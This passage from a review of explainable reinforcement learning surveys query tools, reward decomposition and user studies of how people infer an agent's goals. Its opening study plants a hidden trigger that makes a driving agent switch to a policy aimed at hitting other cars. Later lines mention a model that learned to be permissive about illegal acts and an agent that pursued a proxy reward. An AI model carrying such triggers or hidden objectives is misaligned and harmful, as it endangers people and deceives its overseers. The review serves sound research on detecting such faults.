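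The second study tested whether the tool helps people find a fault. Amitai and colleagues combined two policies in one car. The first drove normally until the car was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, which triggered the second policy to take over and try to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning looked for the trigger while thinking aloud. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five used HIGHLIGHTS with 40 clips in order of importance.

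After a warm-up task with a different fault, the students watched two videos of the faulty car and proposed possible triggers. They then used their tool to test these ideas and gave a final answer. An answer scored 3 points if it named the exact trigger, 1 if it was partly right and 0 if it was unrelated. In the first round, students could also score 2 points by listing the exact trigger among several guesses.

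| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before using the tool | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
| People who revised their hypothesis | 6 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched in the final task | 30 | 47 |

The ASQ-IT group improved and the HIGHLIGHTS group got worse, even though four of the five HIGHLIGHTS members had listed the right trigger at the start. Three of them later rejected it in favour of a vaguer answer. One participant complained that even 100 videos wouldn't help, "because I need to refute". To rule out a trigger, a person needs to see what happens in a particular situation, and HIGHLIGHTS doesn't let users ask for that. Users also noticed that its clips tended to show moments close to a crash without the event that had caused it.

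The evidence is promising but limited, because the groups were too small for a statistical test and started from different scores. Part of the HIGHLIGHTS group's decline comes from the scoring. Three of its members began with 2 points for a list that included the right answer. The final round required a single answer, so their scores could only rise to 3 or fall to 1 or 0.

The task also suited ASQ-IT unusually well, because the fault depended on the car's lane and its position relative to another car, and users could select both from the menus. Several students instead suspected speed or a change of lane. A fault triggered by speed would have been much harder to find because the menus had no entry for speed, which participants in the first study had asked for. Choosing their own queries did not protect users from confirmation bias, which left one ASQ-IT user more confident in an answer that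 was only partly right.

Amitai and colleagues accept that a static summary may be enough for someone who needs only a general impression. They suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS and moving on to queries if something looks odd.

### Asking in plain language

Menus restrict what people can ask, and choosing between explanation methods requires expertise. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with language models. A user types a question about a trained policy in ordinary language. One model selects an explanation method, three others write, check and debug any code the answer requires, and a fifth describes the result in words.

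The test case is a policy that controls two pumps feeding four connected water tanks. The system can estimate how much each measurement contributed to an action. It can also simulate the future and split the expected reward by goal and by time, which shows, for example, that the policy corrects one tank's level before another's. Users can also ask what would happen with a different action, a different style of control or a different policy.

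For questions about style, the system has to turn an adjective into a number. If a user asks about more conservative control, it smooths the sequence of pump voltages:

new voltage = previous new voltage + α × (original voltage − previous new voltage)

Suppose the original policy raises a pump from 2 volts to 5 in one step. With α = 0.3, the smoothed version raises it to 2.9, then 3.53, then 3.97, gradually approaching 5. An α above 1 produces "aggressive" control, which overshoots. But an engineer who says "conservative" may mean keeping the tanks well below the point of overflow, and the system would answer fluently about smoother pumping instead.

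Kim and colleagues wrote 90 test questions and ran them ten times. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, chose the right method for 97.5 per cent of them when its instructions included examples. The smallest model they tried did so for 88.7 per cent. Newer models would probably do better, but the explanation also has to be true of the policy, and the person has to understand it. Kim and colleagues judged the explanations themselves on a few cases and did not test them with users.

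The simulations also require a model of the tanks, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may not exist for a real plant. If the simulated tanks drain faster than the real ones, the answer to a what-if query will be wrong even though the policy, the method and the wording are correct.

### Asking about a team

A team of robots is harder to explain, because each robot may follow its own policy and see only what is nearby. Without a shared clock, it can be impossible to tell which of two tasks came first. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) include this uncertainty in the answers to people's questions.

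Suppose robot 1 clears an obstacle and then joins robot 2 to rescue a victim, while robot 3 puts out a fire elsewhere. Robot 1's record shows that the obstacle came before the rescue, but no record shows whether the fire or the rescue came first. The method draws a diagram of the known orderings for each run, then applies the simplification algorithm that Hayes and Shah used to many runs. If a user asked when robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim, the method would answer that the obstacle *must* be cleared first and the fire *may* need to be put out first. It handles "why not" questions and questions about what the robots do next similarly.

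In a simulated rescue with nine robots and seven tasks, this approach gave "when" answers averaging 11 conditions, compared with 54 from applying Hayes and Shah's method to each robot and combining the results. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, it produced an answer with 153 conditions, all marked "may", which reflected the uncertainty but which hardly anyone could use.

Boggess and colleagues tested whether people could make predictions from explanations. Twenty-one participants read explanations from a new method and an older one, then answered questions such as whether a robot would succeed on a second map. They did far better with the new explanations on all three types of question. Some of this advantage probably comes from the test, which offered "maybe" as an answer and asked which tasks *could* happen next, while the older method's explanations include only certainties.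 Participants also read prepared explanations instead of asking their own questions, so the study is stronger evidence for the usefulness of the answers than for the value of being able to ask.

### Setting the situation with sliders

The tools described so far mostly start from situations the agent has already encountered. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) includes a state explorer that lets users create a situation. For a simulated one-legged robot, users move sliders to set the position and speed of its parts. A picture of the robot changes to match, and the tool shows which rule applies, the formula for the action and the result. Users can keep moving a slider to find out how far a feature must change before a different rule applies.

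The rules come from a simplified copy of the policy. ORCAID divides the possible states into regions and fits a linear formula to the policy's actions in each one. The boundaries between regions can combine several features, which takes fewer rules than testing one feature at a time. In a task where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, two rules matched the original policy's performance. They set the car's push to either 0.8x + 0.4 or 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is position, v is velocity, and a positive push is to the right.

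If both x and v are 0.5, the first formula gives 0.8 and the second gives −0.85. Moving a slider slightly across the boundary can therefore turn a strong push to the right into a strong push to the left. The explorer shows where this happens in the copy. In the original network, the change may come a little earlier or later, or more gradually. The copy and the original can differ in this way even if they perform similarly overall, since two policies can earn the same reward while acting differently in particular states.

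Some evidence suggests that the rules reflect real features of the network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues took rules from symmetrical tasks, mirrored them and used them to override the original policy in the mirrored states. For a simulated swimmer, the best such change raised the total reward by 4.2 per cent, which suggests that the network had not fully learned that left and right are equivalent. The evidence that people can understand the rules is weaker, because it comes from language models rather than people. When six models compared the rules with ordinary decision trees, the results favoured ORCAID in seven of nine tasks.

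### Dashboards for developers

Developers also have interactive tools, mostly for investigating training. Vizarel, which Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider presented in 2020, links plots of an agent's states, actions and rewards to the stored experience it learns from. A developer can select an odd moment in one plot and look for its cause in another. Mishra and colleagues describe several similar tools, including DQNViz, which follows an agent's training on Atari games, and DRLViz, which displays the internal memory of one type of network. As with a query tool, the user chooses what to look at, but has to know what the plots mean. A developer may need a chart of the network's memory to find out why a habit like the box-carrying robot's arose, but a dispatcher would get little from it.

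### One question put to every tool

The tools differ in how much choice they give the user and in what stands behind the answer.

| Tool | Who chooses the question | What the answer rests on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | The designer, through the importance formula | Simulated runs and the agent's own action values | It omits choices that the agent considers minor |
| Hayes and Shah's method | The user, within templates | Observed states, described with set predicates | It blames an available feature for the effect of a missing one |
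| PolicyExplainer | The user, from three question types | A decision tree that imitates the policy | It presents a condition as if it were a reason |
| ASQ-IT | The user, through menus | Recorded clips | It hides failures if the query specifies a successful ending |
| TalkToAgent | The user, in plain language | Several methods, some of which need a simulator | It may answer a different question convincingly |
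| Robot-team queries | The user, from three question types | Task records from many simulated runs | It can list so many possibilities that none is useful |
| ORCAID's explorer | The user, with sliders | Simple formulas that imitate the policy | It can switch actions at a different point from the network |

A dispatcher wants to know why the delivery robot always takes route A. It does so because w, the weight on risk in its objective, is only 1. Three of the tools would give accurate results without revealing this weight. HIGHLIGHTS leaves the choice out. Hayes and Shah's method, applied to logs in which the robot never took another route, would report that it always takes A. ASQ-IT would find no clips of route B.

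A simulation of route B comes closer to an answer. If it splits the score by goal, the dispatcher sees that B loses more for its extra time than it gains for its lower risk. The dispatcher can also find the weight on risk, w, by using a slider to add a delay to route A. The robot switches to B once the delay passes 2.5 minutes. At that point A and B have equal scores, so 12.5 + 2w = 14 + 0.5w, which gives w = 1. To work this out, the dispatcher needs to know each route's time and risk and has to think of trying a delay.

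The result also depends on the slider using the real policy. If it uses a simplified copy that switches to B at 3.5 minutes, the same calculation gives a weight of one third, so the copy's one-minute error would make the robot look three times as careless about pedestrians as it is.

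## Can people tell what goal an agent is pursuing?

A dispatcher who watches the delivery robot can predict tomorrow's route but cannot work out the robot's weight on risk, w, because every value below 8/3 leads to route A. People can therefore predict an agent's next action without knowing its objective, but those predictions may fail once the situation changes. Suppose a new path takes 9 minutes and has a risk of 3. A robot with w = 0 would switch to it, while a robot with w = 2.5 would stay on route A, although both had behaved identically until then.

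The dispatcher could find w by asking what the robot would do if route A were delayed, or by inventing pairs of routes, one quicker and one safer, and asking which the robot would take. The robot takes the safer route only if that route adds fewer than w minutes per unit of risk avoided.

| Extra minutes to avoid one unit of risk | Robot's choice | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Quicker route | w is below 1.5 |
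| 0.75 | Safer route | w is above 0.75 |
| 1.1 | Quicker route | w is below 1.1 |

Three answers narrow the range of possible weights from 0–2.67 to 0.75–1.1, and the true weight is 1. This works because the dispatcher already knows that the score consists of time and risk. If the robot also avoided hills, and the invented routes differed in steepness, the same calculation could give the wrong weight.

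### Right predictions, wrong idea

People can predict a system's choices well even with a mistaken idea of what it is doing. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. The participants then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. One participant chose the post with fewer words and got 87 per cent right, although the algorithm used a formula based on likes, retweets and views. Another algorithm ranked posts by likes alone. Ranking the test posts by replies, retweets or views would have given the same answers, so a perfect score couldn't show which rule a participant had in mind.

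Participants who had the rule exactly right predicted 97.5 per cent of the rankings correctly on average. But 8 per cent of all participants predicted at least 80 per cent correctly even though their idea of the rule matched the real one weakly or not at all. Good predictions in this experiment therefore didn't prove that a person knew the rule.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, tested whether the same people could predict agents' actions and identify their preferences. Two agents had to shoot a dragon in a small grid world. One went around walls to keep costs down, and the other chopped through them to finish sooner. Participants saw what each agent did in ten situations, along with other situations in which it would have acted differently. One group saw examples from RACCER, which looks for situations the agent could soon reach, and the other saw examples from an older method. The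 RACCER group predicted 76 per cent of the agents' actions, compared with 71 per cent for the other group, a significant difference. But they were no better at identifying what the agents preferred. When asked which agent they would choose to save money or time, they were right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the other group and 50 per cent for guessing.

Knowing the reward function doesn't guarantee good predictions either. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners had to pick the reward functions that would produce better policies. When they saw only the functions, they chose correctly 65 per cent of the time, and more than half of the practitioners did no better than chance. Their accuracy rose to 93 per cent when they also saw a score for how well each function agreed with human preferences.

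Many studies still test only whether people can predict an agent's next action. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people looked at positions from the arcade game Ms. Pacman and a decision tree, and worked out which action the tree would choose. A person can do that by following the branches, without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve.

### Splitting the score into named parts

Reward decomposition shows more of an agent's objective by splitting its expected score into named parts. Developers divide the reward function into components, such as speed and safety, and train the agent to estimate the future reward from each component c separately. The action value is the sum of these estimates:

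Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The agent takes the action with the highest total, so the parts are the numbers it acts on, and no simplified copy is involved. Here is an invented example for a delivery robot at a crossing:

| Part of the score | Cross now | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| Pedestrians' safety | −5 | −1 | −4 |
| Battery | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | +1 |

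The total is slightly higher for crossing, but only the parts show why. The robot expects crossing to be worse for pedestrians, the time saved exactly offsets this, and the battery component makes the total for crossing higher. Another robot might have the same totals and predict no danger to pedestrians.

Even the separate parts of the score don't fully reveal the objective. A safety score of −5 for a crossing could mean 5 units of expected risk with a weight of 1, or 2.5 units with a weight of 2. A user needs the expected risk as well as the score to tell whether a robot estimates a higher risk or gives risk more weight.

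Someone also has to divide the reward function into components. Kim and colleagues had a language model rewrite the function's code with named components, which requires access to that code. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) adds a split by time, which Kim and colleagues' tool also offers.

### What reward bars taught people

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test in which 124 people with no background in AI studied an agent playing a simple strategy game. At each of 14 turns, the agent had to attack one of four objects. Participants predicted its choice and then saw what it did. A control group saw nothing more. Other groups also saw a bar chart of the expected reward from each component, a set of saliency maps, or both. A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that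 most affect a network's output.

Afterwards, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Only the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the control group. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars gave better descriptions than people who had not. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars.

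Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had made random moves, some of which hit friendly units, and its estimates still included those losses after the random moves had stopped. The fault was hard to find by watching, because the agent seemed never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option.

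The explanations did not consistently improve predictions. On some turns where the agent's choice was counterintuitive, every group did worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy on three turns and ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Its members could describe the agent better, but they had more information to work through before each prediction.

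Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested knowledge of objectives more directly by asking 286 people which of two rewards an agent valued more, or whether it was indifferent. Some participants watched videos of the agent, either HIGHLIGHTS clips or randomly chosen ones, while others saw still images with reward bars. The bars improved accuracy in a driving game and Ms. Pacman. They did not make people more confident or satisfied than HIGHLIGHTS did, so the improvement would not have been visible in participants' own ratings.

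Participants still had difficulty judging small differences in an agent's priorities. When a driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people with reward bars judged its priorities correctly 44 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 18 to 26 per cent for those with videos. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars very well, because the bars displayed almost exactly what participants had to rank.

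The Ms. Pacman agents show why a list of rewards can mislead people about an agent's goal. In this game, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and a power pill briefly makes the ghosts edible. One agent received 1 point per dot, 5 per power pill and at least 20 per ghost. It concentrated on dots because the maze contains so many. Septon and colleagues had to study the agents' action values and play to decide on the correct answers.

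### Tracing an action to the rewards behind it

Reward decomposition changes how developers build the agent. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent as it is and train extra models, called influence predictors, alongside it. Each one learns from the agent's experience but counts only one source of reward, such as the goal or a dangerous staircase. It estimates the strength of that source's influence, U_c, using the rule

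U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward just received from source c, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over the next actions a′. The bars take the absolute value of r_c, so a staircase with a large penalty has a strong influence, just as a goal with a large reward does.

Suppose a robot takes the long way around a wall and a user asks why it didn't take the short way. The system simulates both routes and averages each predictor's values along them. If the staircase has more influence on the short route, the system fills in a template to say that the short route passes near the stairs and the long one "feels safer". This explanation names something the user can act on, for example by blocking off the stairs.

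Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the method with 81 people, who predicted whether an agent would go up or down to reach a green square. Some coloured shapes carried a penalty, but the researchers did not tell participants which. They rigged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, then showed participants an explanation and let them try two more rounds.

| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
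|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 86% |
| Average action values for the two routes | 67% |
| Heatmap of values across the grid | 63% |
| Correct answer only | 55% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant. The study tested people's predictions and did not ask them to name the agent's objective. Some participants learned part of the objective, and one wrote that purple was dangerous, but the explanation had identified the dangerous shapes for them.

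The influence predictors also do not always match the agent's choices. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined the predictors to choose actions, the results matched the agent's choices 72 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent in states where at least one influence was fairly strong. The explanations are therefore most reliable near large rewards or penalties.

### Choosing among four goals

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked participants only to identify an agent's goal. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different reward functions. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating power pills and ghosts, and a third for every moment it stayed alive. The fourth lost points for every moment alive, which encouraged it to die quickly.

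One hundred people, recruited online, answered four questions about each of four kinds of explanation. For each question, they saw a moment from the game with an explanation of an agent's decision, chose which of the four goals they thought the agent was pursuing, and rated their confidence. After each set of questions, they rated how well they had understood that kind of explanation.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct goal | Average rating for understanding (out of 5) |
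|---|---|---|---|
| Similar moment from training | A video of what the agent did next in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | Text and a chart of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | The parts of the screen that most affected the next move | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would give 25 per cent. Only the training video beat this for all four goals.

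The two explanations that covered the future did better because goals become visible over time. An agent that moves left may be heading for a dot, running from a ghost or trying to meet one. A video of what follows can rule some of these out, but different goals can still produce similar behaviour. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, more people chose power pills and ghosts (46) than dots (41).

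The reward forecast worked well for only one goal. About half of the participants recognised the agent that was trying to die, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other goals, accuracy was close to chance. A steady half point per step would indicate survival and occasional whole points would indicate eating, but participants had to know how each goal was scored to work this out.

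The sentence about the next action seemed to help people identify survival as the goal, which they did 46.5 per cent of the time. But they also chose survival more often than any other goal, in 144 of 400 answers, and only about a third of those choices were correct. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than lose its lives.

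When participants saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. They most often thought that the agent trying to die was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features participants thought mattered for each goal differed from those the network used. A saliency map also looks the same whether a highlighted ghost is something to chase, avoid or run into.

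Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers about the next action, but only about 28 per cent of those answers were right. Of the 48 answers in which they were very confident, 21 per cent were right. Accuracy clearly rose with confidence only for the training videos, from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones. Ratings of understanding were no better as a guide to accuracy. Participants rated the next-action sentence almost as high as the video, but chose the right goal little more than half as often when using it.

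The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the future, because the explanations also differed in form, and the most successful one was the only video. Some participants said they found the explanations or the task confusing. With four questions per explanation, a few careless answers could change a person's score considerably.

### Pictures of what would change the agent's mind

A what-if picture can show whether an agent is seeking or avoiding something, which a saliency map does not show. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) used an image generator to alter a Ms. Pacman scene just enough to change the agent's action. If the agent takes a detour in the original scene but goes straight in an altered one without the ghost, it was probably avoiding the ghost. Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with this older method.

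Participants studied three agents with different reward functions and picked the objects they thought mattered most to each one. Those who saw the altered pictures identified 1.65 of the three agents' priorities on average, compared with 0.8 for those who saw only the original scenes. But they were no more satisfied with what they had seen, and no better at choosing which agent should play on their behalf, whether the aim was to score more points or survive longer. That choice also requires knowledge of the game, since an agent that takes risks to catch ghosts may outscore one that lives longer.

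The pictures were often wrong. When Huber and colleagues gave them to the agents, the agents took the intended action only 46 to 59 per cent of the time, depending on the agent. People seem to have learned something from the overall pattern despite many faulty examples, but relying on a single picture could easily mislead a user.

### Beyond a short list and a familiar game

The explanations in Towers and colleagues' study were static, so participants couldn't remove a ghost, choose another moment or ask what the agent would do with one life left. The results therefore give little evidence of what participants could have learned by asking their own questions.

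The game was also familiar, so people brought expectations about how to play it. Those expectations may make an agent's goal easier to recognise when it is ordinary and harder when it is strange. *Grounding Insight* (2026) examined 816 statements from people who had watched agents that were still learning, and found that these people often mistook exploration for aimless behaviour.

Towers and colleagues also treated the reward function as the correct answer. An agent may learn to pursue something else, like the boat that went for targets instead of the finish. A participant who recognised such an agent's actual goal would be marked wrong.

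Finally, participants chose from four goals, one of which was always right, but someone checking a real system has no such list. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) tried to generate a list automatically for language models. Their method, Obj-Disco, compares a model's answers at successive stages of training. A second language model proposes objectives in plain words, and the method keeps those that best explain the reward and gives each an objective weight.

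People still struggled to recognise these objectives from examples. They chose the right one of four options 39.9 per cent of the time when Obj-Disco selected the examples and 25.5 per cent of the time when the examples were random. But Obj-Disco also found objectives that a prepared list might omit. Chen and colleagues applied it to a model trained with a reward for helpfulness, and one objective it reported was being more permissive when discussing illegal or unethical acts. It found an undesirable objective in 58.8 per cent of 34 runs, compared with 23.5 per cent for a version restricted to three objectives chosen in advance and 44.1 per cent for one restricted to fifteen.

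## Does interacting with an agent teach people more than being shown an explanation?

In most experiments on recognising an agent's goal, participants could only look at explanations that someone else had chosen. Letting them interact can help, depending on the form of interaction and what researchers measure. In a trial with simulated robots, quizzes with follow-up examples improved people's predictions. In experiments with decision aids, what-if tools and chatbots often made people like a system more, or follow it more, without improving their decisions.

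Few studies isolate the effect of interaction. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of 85 papers with user studies, counted 44 that tested interactive interfaces and 42 that tested static ones. Only one paper tested both. The rest can show whether a particular interface worked, but not whether people would have learned as much from a static version.

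Researchers have tested four main forms of interaction, and there are different reasons to expect each one to help:

- Choosing examples: the user sets up a situation and sees what the agent does, which makes it possible to test a personal theory.
- What-if changes: the user alters one feature of a case and sees whether the output changes, which shows what matters and where the decision tips.
- Quizzes: the user predicts the agent's action before seeing it. Taking tests is known to help students learn, and a wrong answer shows what to explain next.
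- Conversation: the user asks a question in words or picks one from a list, without having to know which explanation method would answer it.

### A model of what the learner believes

Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, combined two of these forms, self-chosen examples and quizzes, in a system named AI Teacher. The system also picks examples of a robot's behaviour to show people. Each example is one situation and the action the robot takes in it.

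To choose good examples, AI Teacher needs an estimate of what the learner already believes. It builds on *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017), which models a person watching a robot as inferring its objective from its behaviour. The paper's program keeps a list of candidate objectives, estimates how each possible example would change the person's beliefs, and shows the examples that most favour the true objective.

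AI Teacher does this with candidate policies, using Bayes' rule:

b′(e) ∝ π_e(a|s) × b(e)

Here e is one hypothesis about the robot's policy, and b(e) is how strongly the learner believes it. The term π_e(a|s) is the probability e gives to the action a that the robot takes in state s. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the program multiplies b(e) by π_e(a|s) for each hypothesis and then scales the results to add up to 1.

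One of Qian and Unhelkar's simulated robots does rescue work. It puts out a fire first, then clears debris, picks up a patient and visits a hospital. A newcomer might think that it does the nearest job first, or that it picks up the patient first because it looks like an ambulance. Suppose there is a patient two squares to the robot's left and a fire five squares to its right, and the robot moves right. With invented numbers, the update looks like this:

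| Learner's hypothesis | Belief before | Probability it gave to moving right | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest job first | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 19% |
| Patient first | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 12% |
| Fire first | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 69% |

The example would have taught much less if the fire had been nearer than the patient, because moving right would then also have fitted "nearest job first". Belief in the correct hypothesis would have risen only from 20 to 27 per cent, while belief in "nearest job first" would have risen from 50 to 68 per cent.

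AI Teacher compares examples by how much of the robot's behaviour they would let the learner predict. Suppose "nearest job first" gives the right action in 70 per cent of states, "patient first" in 50 per cent and "fire first" in all states. Weighting these figures by the learner's beliefs gives an expected score of 70 per cent at the start. The first example raises it to 88 per cent and the second to 77 per cent, so the program would rank the first higher. AI Teacher also plans several examples ahead, whereas Huang and colleagues' program picks the best next example each time.

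The calculation is only as good as the list of hypotheses. Qian and Unhelkar generated 24 to 32 for each robot by shuffling the weights in its reward function. If a learner thought the robot moved around the map clockwise, that belief wouldn't be on the list, and the program would choose examples to correct other mistakes. AI Teacher also doesn't use quiz answers to find out what the learner believes.

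### Why people need to see both sides of a choice

Huang and colleagues had already found that people learn less precisely than a perfect Bayesian learner would. They used a simulated self-driving car whose objective combined its distance from another car with features such as acceleration and turning. A perfect learner would rule out every objective under which the observed drive was not the best one, and could identify the car's objective from a single example. People cannot distinguish the best drive from one that is almost as good, so Huang and colleagues also tried models in which a person still considers an objective possible if it would have produced a similar drive.

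In the first experiment, 161 people watched examples and then chose the car's likely path from four options in each of six new situations. Their score depended on whether they were right and how confident they were. Examples chosen using the best approximate model, which compared the physical distance between paths, led to significantly better scores than examples chosen using the model of a perfect learner, but not significantly better scores than randomly selected examples. People who saw more examples did not score higher.

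Participants tended to overgeneralise. Those who had seen the car speed up and merge in front of another car, but never slow down and merge behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front. They did worse on the missing case than people who had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues added examples to cover every type of manoeuvre, and this version did beat the random selection (p = 0.049, before correcting for the number of comparisons). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the teaching method had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

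People who choose their own examples could easily leave the same kind of gap. Someone who believes the car is aggressive may set up only situations in which an aggressive car and a moderately cautious one would both merge in front.

### What the AI Teacher trial found

Qian and Unhelkar recruited 24 people aged 18 to 31, most of whom had no experience with robots. Each person learned about three simulated robots. One was the rescue robot, another navigated a room with numbered doors, and the third sorted waste from a conveyor belt. Participants had 25 examples per robot and used a different teaching method for each:

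- Direct teaching: Huang and colleagues' program chose all the examples.
- Self-chosen examples: the participant set up situations and asked what the robot would do.
- Mixed teaching: the participant divided the 25 examples between AI Teacher's choices and their own.

Participants then answered 20 multiple-choice questions about what the robot would do in particular situations, and ranked a list of its possible objectives. On average, they predicted 75 per cent of the actions correctly. Many found the recycling robot easy to understand even though it had about 80,000 possible states. The navigation robot had only 400, but participants had more trouble with it, perhaps because it did unexpected things such as driving backwards.

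On the recycling robot, participants who had mixed teaching scored 90 per cent and those who had direct teaching scored 68 per cent. Participants with mixed teaching also scored higher on the other two robots. Across the whole trial, however, the teaching method had no statistically significant effect on predicting actions (p = 0.17) or identifying objectives (p = 0.22). It did have a significant effect on how participants rated the learning experience (p = 0.049).

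The gap of 22 percentage points is weaker evidence for interaction than it appears. Each participant learned about the recycling robot by only one method, so the gap comes from comparing eight people with eight others. The two groups also got their ready-made examples from different sources, AI Teacher for mixed teaching and the older program for direct teaching, so interaction was not the only difference between them. But people who chose all their own examples did about as well as those with mixed teaching, so if the advantage is real, much of it probably came from being able to choose.

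Qian and Unhelkar write in their abstract that the results suggest interactive teaching can "reduce the amount of time it takes" to form an accurate mental model. But they report no measurements of time, and every participant had the same number of examples. The trial gives good evidence that people liked choosing examples, but only weak evidence that they learned more. In the final survey, 92 per cent rated their own examples as important to their learning, and 63 per cent rated the quizzes as important. Three-quarters wanted both kinds of example and to decide the proportions themselves.

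### Quizzes that respond to mistakes

AI Teacher's quizzes did not show participants whether their answers were right, although they could check by requesting an example. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, tested quizzes that did give feedback, with a much larger sample of 68 people in each of three groups.

In one of their two games, a robot delivers a package and tries to avoid mud. The penalty for crossing a patch of mud equals the penalty for taking three steps. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid the mud, a viewer can infer that the mud penalty is equal to at least two steps. If it goes straight through when the detour would take four extra steps, the penalty is equal to at most four. A viewer who has missed this upper limit will expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour, and a quiz can reveal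 that mistake.

One group only watched examples that a program had chosen in advance. Another also took quizzes and saw the correct path after a wrong answer. The last group did all of this, but after a wrong answer they also saw a new example aimed at the mistake and took further quizzes until they got the point right. The program chose these new examples using an estimate of each learner's beliefs, which it updated after every example and answer.

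Lee and colleagues then asked all participants to predict the robot's path in new situations. They measured regret, or how much less reward the predicted path would earn than the best path.

| Teaching method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.42 |
| Examples and quizzes with correct answers | 0.29 |
| Examples, quizzes and follow-up on mistakes | 0.24 |

Full follow-up reduced regret by 43 per cent compared with examples alone, a significant difference. Quizzes without follow-up did not differ significantly from either. Most of the benefit of follow-up came from the harder game, in which a robot could save effort by fetching a skateboard. Every group had the same median number of examples and quizzes combined, so the improvement isn't simply due to more material.

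This is the strongest evidence here that interaction improves predictions of an agent's behaviour. But the program, not the learners, chose the questions, and it used the learners' mistakes to decide what to show next. Participants with full follow-up were also unaware of the benefit, as they rated their understanding no higher than the others did. In the harder game, people found quizzes without follow-up less usable than examples alone, and several said they wanted more examples to clear up their confusion.

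Making learners do more work doesn't always help. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) used the same kind of games and asked some people to explain their predictions, and others to find and correct a mistake in a path. Both techniques have helped students in classrooms. Of 39 participants, 30 returned for a second test a day or so later. Narayan concludes that the techniques seem to improve memory of the policy. The group averages differed in that direction, but none of the differences was significant. The second test had only 8 to 12 people per group, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

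People who usually reasoned about costs and rewards in their written explanations predicted the robot's path better than most of those who copied earlier examples or restated the task. This kind of reasoning may help, or people who understand the robot may find it easier to reason this way.

### Understanding an algorithm and making better decisions

An online experiment in 2018 produced some of the clearest evidence in favour of letting people make what-if changes. It used an algorithm that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong accept to strong reject. Some of the 199 participants could change an applicant's test scores and other details and see how the decision responded. Others could only browse a fixed set of applicants or look at a static explanation of the decision.

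On 12 questions about the algorithm, people with the interactive versions averaged about 7.2 correct answers, compared with 5.6 for the static versions and 4.6 for people who saw only a list of the details it used. The interactive groups also felt they understood the algorithm better, but they did not trust it more. Some participants objected to having a computer make such decisions at all. The interactive groups also spent four to five minutes longer on the task, which may explain part of their advantage.

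Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people make better decisions with an AI system when they can change its input and see whether the prediction changes. In two tasks, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release before trial. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each task had 1,296 participants. Some saw the AI's prediction with the important features highlighted, and others could also change the defendant's details or delete words from the biography.

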